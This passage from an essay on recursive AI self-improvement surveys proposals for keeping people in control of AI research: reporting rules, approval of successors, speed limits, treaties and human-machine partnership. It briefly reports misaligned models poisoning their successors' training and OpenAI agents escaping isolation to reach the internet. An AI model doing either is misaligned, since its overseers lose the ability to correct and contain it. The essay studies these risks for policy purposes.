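Nobody knows the value of *a*. A more capable model might understand people's intentions better and find faults that its predecessor missed, which would lower *a*. But if a model writes its successor's training data and grades the answers, it will mark its own misjudgments as correct, which could raise *a*. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could also "poison" the development of their successors. A system that did this on purpose would be trying to preserve the error, and might get better at it with each generation.

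Errors could also appear suddenly. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving the aims and nothing repairs a failure, the aims survive fifty handovers only about 60 percent of the time. Shorter generations leave people less time to notice a failure. Twenty generations take ten years at six months each, but only about nine months at two weeks each.

There is some evidence that machines could help lower a. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem much like the one people will face. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0 percent, where the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, where it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent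 in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had a number to improve, and nobody has a comparable number for whether a successor's aims are right. If the agents devised one themselves, it could contain their errors.

### Losing the people who could correct it

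People could limit the error by finding and fixing faults between generations. But Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to do this. The loss would grow as the machines did better, because people would get less practice at spotting faults and newcomers would have less reason to spend years learning the job.

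Some of this handover may have started. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two anecdotes. A good manager needn't do the work personally, but one who has never done it will struggle to tell when a confident report is wrong. AI systems could do the checking instead, but people would then have to trust those systems' aims too, and Chan, Winter and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

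Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, objects that the companies intend human oversight to shrink. There aren't enough people to watch all the agents the companies hope to use, so the companies will have to rely on AI to explain what is happening in their own data centres. Piper, a journalist, imagines a future head of research who gets an AI-written report on the most powerful models in history, then gets the next one almost before they finish reading it. In this scenario, two years of work takes two weeks, according to a summary by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust. Piper is convinced that the public would try to stop this if they knew about it. Piper says that the plan is for "next spring", a year before OpenAI's own target, but the objection doesn't depend on the date.

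OpenAI had set out its position two days earlier. It says that people still make the main decisions, and that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement a good idea. In its view, whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Pachocki calls keeping people in the improvement process the core challenge of automating AI research.

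This mostly describes who decides now, which Piper doesn't dispute. Piper asks whether people could still decide well once they depended on AI-written reports, and neither company claims to have solved that problem. People who couldn't would be like the laboratory staff who signed forty summaries they couldn't check. Pachocki himself believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He and Piper want outside rules, but OpenAI is building the automated researcher before those rules exist.

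### Whether it is bad to be a beneficiary

If the machines pursue the right aims and keep doing so, people will get cures, wealth and safety without helping to produce them.

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, thinks people would lose something important, their moral agency. A moral agent can take responsibility for their actions, while a moral patient can benefit or suffer but doesn't take charge of their own life. People are both, but Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He expects machines to take over most paid work, and then much of the thinking behind government decisions. An official who follows an algorithm's advice without understanding it is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". People could still act as agents in private life, but even there, digital assistants already match them with partners and prompt them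 to exercise. A basic income would replace lost wages, but Danaher considers it in some ways "agency-denying", because people would receive a living instead of earning one.

Being a beneficiary of machines in medicine alone seems harmless, and Danaher accepts that losing agency in one activity, such as driving, can free people to use it elsewhere. He worries about people losing every major outlet for agency at once. His argument therefore applies more to an intelligence explosion than to ordinary automation, because an explosion could produce machines that are better than people at everything.

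In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Berman Chan replies that Danaher has to show both that AI would be friendly and that most people would rely on it too much. Chan argues that unfriendly AI would either destroy people or provoke them into fighting back, which takes plenty of agency. The point about unfriendly AI doesn't answer Danaher here, because the case for delegation already assumes friendly machines.

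The point about reliance is stronger. Chan cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any experiences they wanted for life. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives. But plugging in is a single, dramatic choice, whereas people come to rely on an assistant through many small conveniences. Chan allows that people might give in despite their intentions, but says Danaher must prove they would. Danaher describes a real danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

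In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Bostrom considers a "post-instrumental" world, where everything has gone right and no practical purpose requires human effort. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates shallow redundancy, in which machines do people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even working on oneself is pointless. For example, tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could give them new skills without study.

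Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could cope with shallow redundancy. For deep redundancy, he suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, and that AI could give people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything of value, since loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning or defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

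Bostrom's book makes it hard to insist that people who benefit from AI progress without driving it must have bad lives. Meeting a challenge that an AI designed for your enjoyment doesn't make you a driver, but you might not mind. People could also have a say in what happens without doing useful work, as shareholders can without working at the company. But shareholders have a say because the law makes managers listen to them, and people who do no useful work would need something similar.

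### Whether institutions would keep serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that this dependence may matter even more. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour. Consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work, and their spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, so businesses have to make things people want. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve in the army and police, where they can refuse orders. In "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, governments depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

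If AI replaced people in all these roles, the pressure to serve them would weaken, even if every machine followed its instructions. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't. At first people might grow richer while losing influence. Later, machines could outcompete them for land and energy, and people could struggle to afford necessities. State redistribution would replace their income but leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Danaher complained that basic income turns people into recipients. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also raises the question of what would make the government keep paying.

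AI researchers may be among the first to lose their leverage. Forethought suggests they could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI can do their research.

Institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need, such as retired people, evidently in part because of laws, votes and affection. But retired people live among relatives and fellow voters whose work is still in demand, so we can't infer from their example what would happen if nobody's work were. People might also live off investments managed by AI advisers. That could work for those who own something, as long as the state protected their property. But if they lost their savings, they couldn't fall back on wages as workers can today.

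*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates these dangers as about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. This is a good objection if everyone has a capable AI that serves them, since it could warn them early and bargain on their behalf. It is much weaker if the capable AI serves ministries and companies, because people are losing influence over those institutions. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whom the AI serves, which the word "aligned" doesn't specify.

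*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political upheaval could well interrupt that progress. But an explosion that took only months might be over before either could stop it, so the objection is stronger against slow scenarios than fast ones.

### Decisions that can't wait for better machines

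Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem humans have to solve, because aligned machines would solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. A huge manual search for new drugs, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. But they argue that other problems will arrive too early or take too long to fix.

One risk is that people seize power. A small group could use only moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence built later might not restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Human takeover could well come before AI takeover, since AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

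Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by squeezing the events of the last century into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Even with superb AI advisers, he would have had to understand and trust their advice at human speed. Officials who had never used such advisers might well ignore them.

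Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, so both could gain by promising now to share. Once one country has won, it has little reason to make that promise, and machines that faithfully serve its aims have little reason to suggest it.

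## Keeping the decisions with people by rule

Once machines do AI research better than people, a company will have no practical reason to wait for a person to decide. The obvious way to make it wait is a rule. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop serving people when they stop depending on them, but a rule can create a new dependence. If no training run may start without a certain official's consent, whoever wants the run needs that official, even if the official knows little about neural networks.

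The best argument for such rules is that some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. A country that requires human approval for longer than necessary loses time but can repeal the rule next year, whereas one that lets AI development proceed without human decisions too early may find that its experts have lost the skills to take over again. Rules also require less agreement than delegation does, because people who disagree about what a superintelligence should aim for can still agree that nobody should build one until they have settled the question.

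Rules that keep decisions with people cause delays, and those delays matter. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. So it makes sense to start with the rules that cause the least delay.

### Reporting on automation

The mildest rule would make companies tell the government how far they have automated their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest reporting the share of research contributions that come from AI systems, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide whether to use a new system more widely internally.

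An official who read these reports could notice that an intelligence explosion was starting, and then ask questions, send auditors or propose a stricter rule, but they wouldn't decide anything about a particular model. At present outsiders could easily miss the start of an explosion, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them.

Existing laws do only a little to keep decisions with people. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires a framework that covers internal models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a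 Washington think tank, points out that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. But they must send regulators their main report on a model when they put it on the market, so they may not have to file one for a model they never release. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify what to measure.

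Two bills introduced in the US Congress in summer 2026 would do more. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. But these reporting duties wouldn't let anyone outside the company veto the next model.

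Somebody in government also has to understand the reports. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies.

### Approving each successor

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines for AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This included building new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers the loop that Good described.

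A person can assist while doing very little of the work, but approval requires someone who can refuse. Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Here, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general prompt, under human supervision. Someone who writes that prompt has arguably assisted, so most of the protection has to come from requiring approval.

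How much the approver knows depends on when they are asked. Before training, they could see the planned data and methods, the amount of computing power, and how the previous model behaved, but they would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet. Before the model is used, they could see test results, but by then it may already be dangerous, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke out during an internal test. A rule that covered only public releases would have applied too late to stop them.

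Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could examine systems before companies use them internally, and that some tests should take place on networks with no outside connection. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve both deployments and large training runs. Its example of "large" is a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Phones can now run models of that size, so an agency would have to keep raising the threshold or receive more applications than it could handle.

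Anthropic has also called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Officials would decide based on test results, and a model would presumably go ahead unless someone found a fault.

Approval can become a formality, as in the hypothetical laboratory where the staff signed every summary. To prevent this, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside the companies with the kind of access employees have. They would examine how the companies train their models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Banks sometimes have resident supervisors of this kind. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said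 OpenAI would too. By November Anthropic had begun working with them.

Embedded evaluators would solve the problem of access, but they might still not understand what they saw. One remedy is to require the developer to prove that its system is safe. Evaluators who can't judge a system's safety themselves can often tell when nobody has explained to them why it is safe, and they could refuse approval for that reason alone. This would keep approval meaningful for longer than a rule that lets a model through unless somebody finds a fault. It would fail if AI systems became good at writing convincing but false explanations.

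### Limiting how fast capabilities rise

People could set a speed limit instead of judging every model. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The main human decision would then be a number, which legislators could debate in advance and officials could apply using only a measurement. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that an explosion could eventually fit a year of progress, at today's pace, into about five weeks. If the law allowed only one year of progress per calendar year, a company moving at that speed from the start of January would use up its allowance in early February. It would then have 47 weeks to test and repair its models and put them to use.

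IFP prefers a more targeted version. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the term vague and proposed a definition in which experts would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection against misuse or new applications. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

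A speed limit on AI progress is only as reliable as the tests used to measure that progress. By Anthropic's own measurements, its Mythos models put AI progress on a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A limit based on one set of tests could therefore be in force while a limit based on the other was not. Companies could also choose training methods that improved their models in ways the tests didn't measure, and an average score could hide a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. IFP's thresholds would catch such a jump better than a general cap, provided that somebody had anticipated the skill.

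Governments could instead limit how much more capable a company's internal models are than its public ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies future AI scenarios, recommends trying to narrow this gap, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the group's larger plan, supports the idea. Such a limit would let many more people see how capable AI was becoming. But a company could also comply by releasing its strongest models sooner, even though the rule is meant to improve safety.

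Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. A slowdown is more useful now because researchers can study the models that cause concern. But this argument supports a limit only while people are learning from the delay.

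### Getting rivals to wait

A company that skips human approval may pull ahead of one that waits for it, because each of its cycles is shorter. This gives every company a reason to drop approval, even if all of them would prefer to keep it.

The companies seem to share that preference. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026. But endorsing a slowdown is easy, and Connor Martin, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued three days later that competing incentives could make one unlikely.

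A law could deal with much of the problem inside one country by making every company wait. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits within the United States today, without new technology. Amodei says some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. But a U.S. law wouldn't bind Chinese companies and could leave American ones at a disadvantage.

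Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everybody could verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai infer that both the United States and China would have to take part. A person in charge of the pause would use inspectors' reports and the results of safety research to decide whether the trigger had occurred and whether it was safe to resume.

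In his November essay, Amodei is less enthusiastic about the idea. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. His position is compatible with Anthropic's conditions, since nobody can yet verify a pause, but it suggests the company might not be eager to pause even if verification were possible.

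The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the project calls "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified that it did. The two governments would therefore decide how fast to go, using information from their own regulators and each other's inspectors.

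Under Plan A, people stay in charge only until they are sure that AI systems are aligned, and then they hand over control. In effect, the plan is ten years of rules followed by delegation, and the last important decision people make is when to end the rules.

#### What inspectors could check

Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues training could take the lead. Nuclear verification took decades to develop, and Anthropic doubts that there is as much time for AI. But Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. These centres are hard to conceal because one can use as much electricity as a small city.

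It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several ways to find out. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun elsewhere a job that an operator says its chips performed and compare the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

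An explosion driven by software makes this harder still. A thousand AI agents searching for better algorithms could look much like a thousand agents doing a customer's accounts. Many of their experiments might be small, so inspectors who watched only for giant training runs could miss much of the feedback loop. An agreement would have to cover how companies use their existing models, and monitoring that is far more intrusive than counting chips. Agreements on the largest training runs seem achievable sooner, and would at least slow the part of the process that needs the most hardware.

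### Not building it

The strictest rule is not to build such systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these traits, such as a system that designs proteins brilliantly but does nothing else.

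Aguirre would enforce this with hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which security features in the chips would partly enforce. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. The cap on running AI is particularly relevant to an intelligence explosion because it would limit how many artificial researchers a company could employ, however good its algorithms became.

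Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international ban, and hope people will use the time to make themselves more intelligent before building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the same institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications.

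*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sketches how such a ban could work. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. A country planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first send an international agency all the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse the run if it didn't get enough access, and could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no approval.

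If the agency didn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. This protects researchers from a lazy agency, but an overworked one could let a run go ahead without anybody having read the application.

The treaty would also ban research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to develop. To enforce this, the agency could interview researchers and track where they work. These methods suit a world where few human experts know how to build frontier models. They would be of little use if AI agents did the research, so the ban would be much easier to enforce before that happens.

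A ban would give people more control over whether AI progress stops than any other rule would. They would later decide whether to lift it, ideally based on evidence that someone had solved alignment. But a ban would keep people in charge mainly by preventing an intelligence explosion. Anyone who wants people to steer one has to accept a weaker rule, and with it some risk that people will lose control.

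### Who holds the brake

A government with the power to halt AI research could abuse that power. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a badly designed mechanism that lets a government slow every company except its favourite. Companies could also benefit from such rules. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case to end open-source AI and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown.

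A company can benefit from a good rule, so Palihapitiya's suspicion doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, but it is a reason to let somebody else write the rule and to publish thresholds that apply to everyone. It also helps if the people who measure a model's abilities aren't the ones who decide what happens next.

The danger of abuse is greatest with a ban. The draft treaty would let countries sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed, if they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence and gentler measures had failed. It has some safeguards. The agency's director could change the computing limits alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a 15-member council approved it. Countries could also challenge the misuse of force. However, the UN Security Council's five permanent members would always sit on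 the 15-member council, so they would be judging cases in which they had an interest.

Leaving AI companies alone wouldn't avoid concentrated power either. A company with a closed loop and no outside oversight might gain more power than any regulator. The risk of abuse is a strong argument against secret or unlimited powers to halt research, but a weak one against reporting and embedded evaluators, which mostly give outsiders information.

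### Whether control needs drastic measures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control without drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, for example, because owners first had to redesign them. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

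Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's capabilities from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people connect it to. They expect people to limit that power by familiar means such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, and they think more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Companies have a commercial reason to control their systems, because a poorly controlled one makes too many errors to be useful. Cautious self-driving car companies, for example, have done better than careless ones. Limits on who may build AI, by contrast, would concentrate it in a few hands and leave society more vulnerable if those few failed.

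Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. Epoch's tests didn't detect faster progress even after AI had taken over much of the coding. Anthropic expects that elections, long-term drug studies and other slow human processes will still set the pace of most people's lives, even if a laboratory works as fast as its computers. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did very little economic damage.

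AI companies have adopted AI very quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A laboratory doesn't have to persuade customers, retrain a profession or wait for a regulator before it uses its own model. Slow adoption elsewhere gives hospitals and ministries time to adapt, but it doesn't slow laboratories' use of AI to develop AI. Ordinary controls can also fail. The Hugging Face break-in began when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reach the internet.

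Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI can fix its security, as companies do after other accidents, and that the small amount of damage supports their view. This reply is reasonable as long as accidents stay small and people understand the systems well enough to repair them. It is less reassuring if a system improves substantially between repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so they largely agree with the mildest rules. They disagree with Chan, Winter and colleagues about whether to prepare limits on AI research before anyone has shown that ordinary controls are inadequate.

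## Improving people and machines as partners

A rule can keep people in the loop after their work has stopped being useful, but it then has to survive pressure from everyone who would gain by dropping it. Supporters of partnership would rather keep people's work useful by improving the combination of people and machines through better tools, methods and training, without implants. Three versions of this idea appeared in the decade before Good's 1965 paper.

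### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist Ashby wanted to do for thought what engineers had done for physical power (*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, 1956). In his comparison, the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the great gain in physical power came when engineers learned to control natural sources of energy. A modern workman might command a thousand horsepower while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one.

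He argued that intelligence is a matter of selection, because the hard part of finding an answer is rejecting everything else. Producing possible answers is easy, since any long enough random sequence contains all of them. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

People can amplify their power of selection by choosing what does the selecting. A gardener picks one sieve, and the sieve separates thousands of stones from the soil. In Ashby's example, he decides which of two plumbers to telephone, which takes one bit of information. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes about 15.6 bits.

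Ashby hoped people could state what they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine would search for an arrangement of society that achieved it. Trying every combination of a thousand quantities with a hundred possible values each would be hopeless. But if the machine could find the right value for each quantity separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby thought many social problems would at least partly break up like this.

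In this scheme people set the direction by choosing the goal, but they choose it once, and then the machine works without them. That is close to delegation and has the same weakness. A police state might meet Ashby's conditions on jobs and crime, and nobody would be involved in the search to object.

### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted people to stay involved while the machine worked. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree, for example, depends on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae depend on the fig for food. Licklider hoped people and computers, which are also unlike each other, would become similarly close partners.

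In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

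Licklider acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate. But if his figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would let him do nearly seven times as much work, and could also free him to choose more interesting problems. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely situations. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations and do the routine work between decisions.

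J. C. R. Licklider didn't call a system symbiotic just because people worked in it. In some large control systems of his day, people handled only what engineers had failed to automate, so they were "there more to help than to be helped". An AI laboratory could gradually reach the same state while keeping all its employees.

Licklider said people would set the partnership's goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would probably do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He was therefore arguing for making the most of an interim period, which has already lasted far longer than 15 years.

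### Engelbart's loop

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, added the feedback loop in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person as one part of a system that also includes language, tools, methods and training. He borrowed the term "intelligence amplification" from Ashby, but used it to mean raising the intelligence of the whole system rather than anyone's native intelligence.

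One of Engelbart's examples was an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts. Besides saving typing, it would let writers put down ideas in any order and rearrange them later, so they could attempt more complicated arguments. They might then want new filing methods, which would make other changes worthwhile. He thought people's intellectual effectiveness was limited much less by their intelligence than by how they organised their work.

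He recommended starting with computer programmers and taking the quickest gains first. His plan works like this:

1. Four to six people build a simple tool that helps them with their own programming.
2. They learn to use it and change their working methods to take advantage of it.
3. With the better tool and methods, they build the next tool.
4. They keep repeating this, while a related group turns the results into systems for people in other fields.

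Good's loop also begins with people building a machine. In the next round, Good's machine takes over as the designer, whereas Engelbart's designers are the same people with better equipment. The gains in Good's loop are in the machine, so the next machine can use them immediately. Some of the gains in Engelbart's loop are in people's skills and habits, so people have to learn each new tool before the next round can benefit fully. Engelbart's loop has to keep people in it to remain the same loop, so the speed at which they learn limits how fast it can run.

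Improving the means of improvement still works. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this strategy produced most of the large gains in a biology project that people steered with a few short messages a day.

One of Engelbart's nine reasons for choosing programming was that anyone can test whether a program works. This also let companies train AI to program especially well, and people have now handed AI much of the work that Engelbart hoped would make them more capable.

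Engelbart's report contains hints of this reversal. In a fictional demonstration, the computer takes "the executive seat" and asks the user questions. In another passage, an assistant carries out a complicated routine that neither partner needs to understand, and stops only to hand the person the steps it can't do. This closely resembles what Licklider refused to call symbiosis. Once a tool can design better tools than its users can, nothing in Engelbart's plan keeps the users in the designer's role, and his loop becomes the one Good described, in which machines design better machines.

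### Whether the explosion is already under way

Engelbart remarked that, in a sense, artificial intelligence had been developing for centuries, because people had steadily added to what their brains could do alone. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, goes further and argues that the intelligence explosion has already begun. In Tyler's view, an explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not an ultraintelligent machine, and civilisation is such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programmers have long relied on software to translate their code and find their mistakes. It doesn't matter that individual people aren't becoming more intelligent, because the networks of people and machines that design today's computers are improving.

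Conitzer (2026) says in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI already seems to be greatly speeding up the creation of new models, though people are still needed for some steps. In August 2026, leading developers told Axios that AI systems were beginning to speed up their own development.

They are right that a feedback loop exists, but a loop can run for a very long time without an explosion, as Chollet pointed out about civilisation. Tyler traces the process back to the first brains and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years. If that counts as part of an intelligence explosion, the term no longer refers specifically to what worried Good, a rise too fast for people to keep up with.

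Tyler concedes that machines are gradually replacing the human part of the partnership. Tyler expects people to keep reviewing the machines' code, but less often as they grow more confident in it, and therefore doubts that progress will suddenly speed up when people are finally no longer involved.

Gradual replacement can still produce a sudden speed-up. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and machines need almost no time for any work they take over. Once machines do 90 hours' worth of the work, the project takes about 10 hours, and once they do 99, it takes about one. If machines take over another hour's worth each month, the first tenfold speed-up takes seven and a half years and the next takes nine months.

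The reviews could also continue after they have stopped affecting decisions. Conitzer compares them to bail hearings in which a computer labels someone "high-risk" without much explanation. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment that its even more capable successor is safe.

A fast loop does not have to exclude people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including its human researchers, and allows that a highly closed loop can retain substantial human participation if the system evaluates and integrates the AI's contributions efficiently. That becomes harder as machines produce more work to evaluate. If human participation tends to shrink, someone would have to maintain it deliberately.

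### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people, so that each makes the other better at it. At present, models mostly acquire collaboration skills as a by-product of general progress. Models became much better at coding once developers deliberately worked on it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same to happen with collaboration.

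People and AI would work together through the whole research cycle, identifying problems, creating benchmarks, suggesting methods, designing and running experiments, and analysing what went wrong. They would also collaborate on computing systems, safety methods, written reports and real-world uses, and on developing the values that AI systems should follow. Weston and Foerster have people and AI share nearly every job, whereas Licklider gave people and computers different ones. Weston and Foerster don't say who decides when the partners disagree.

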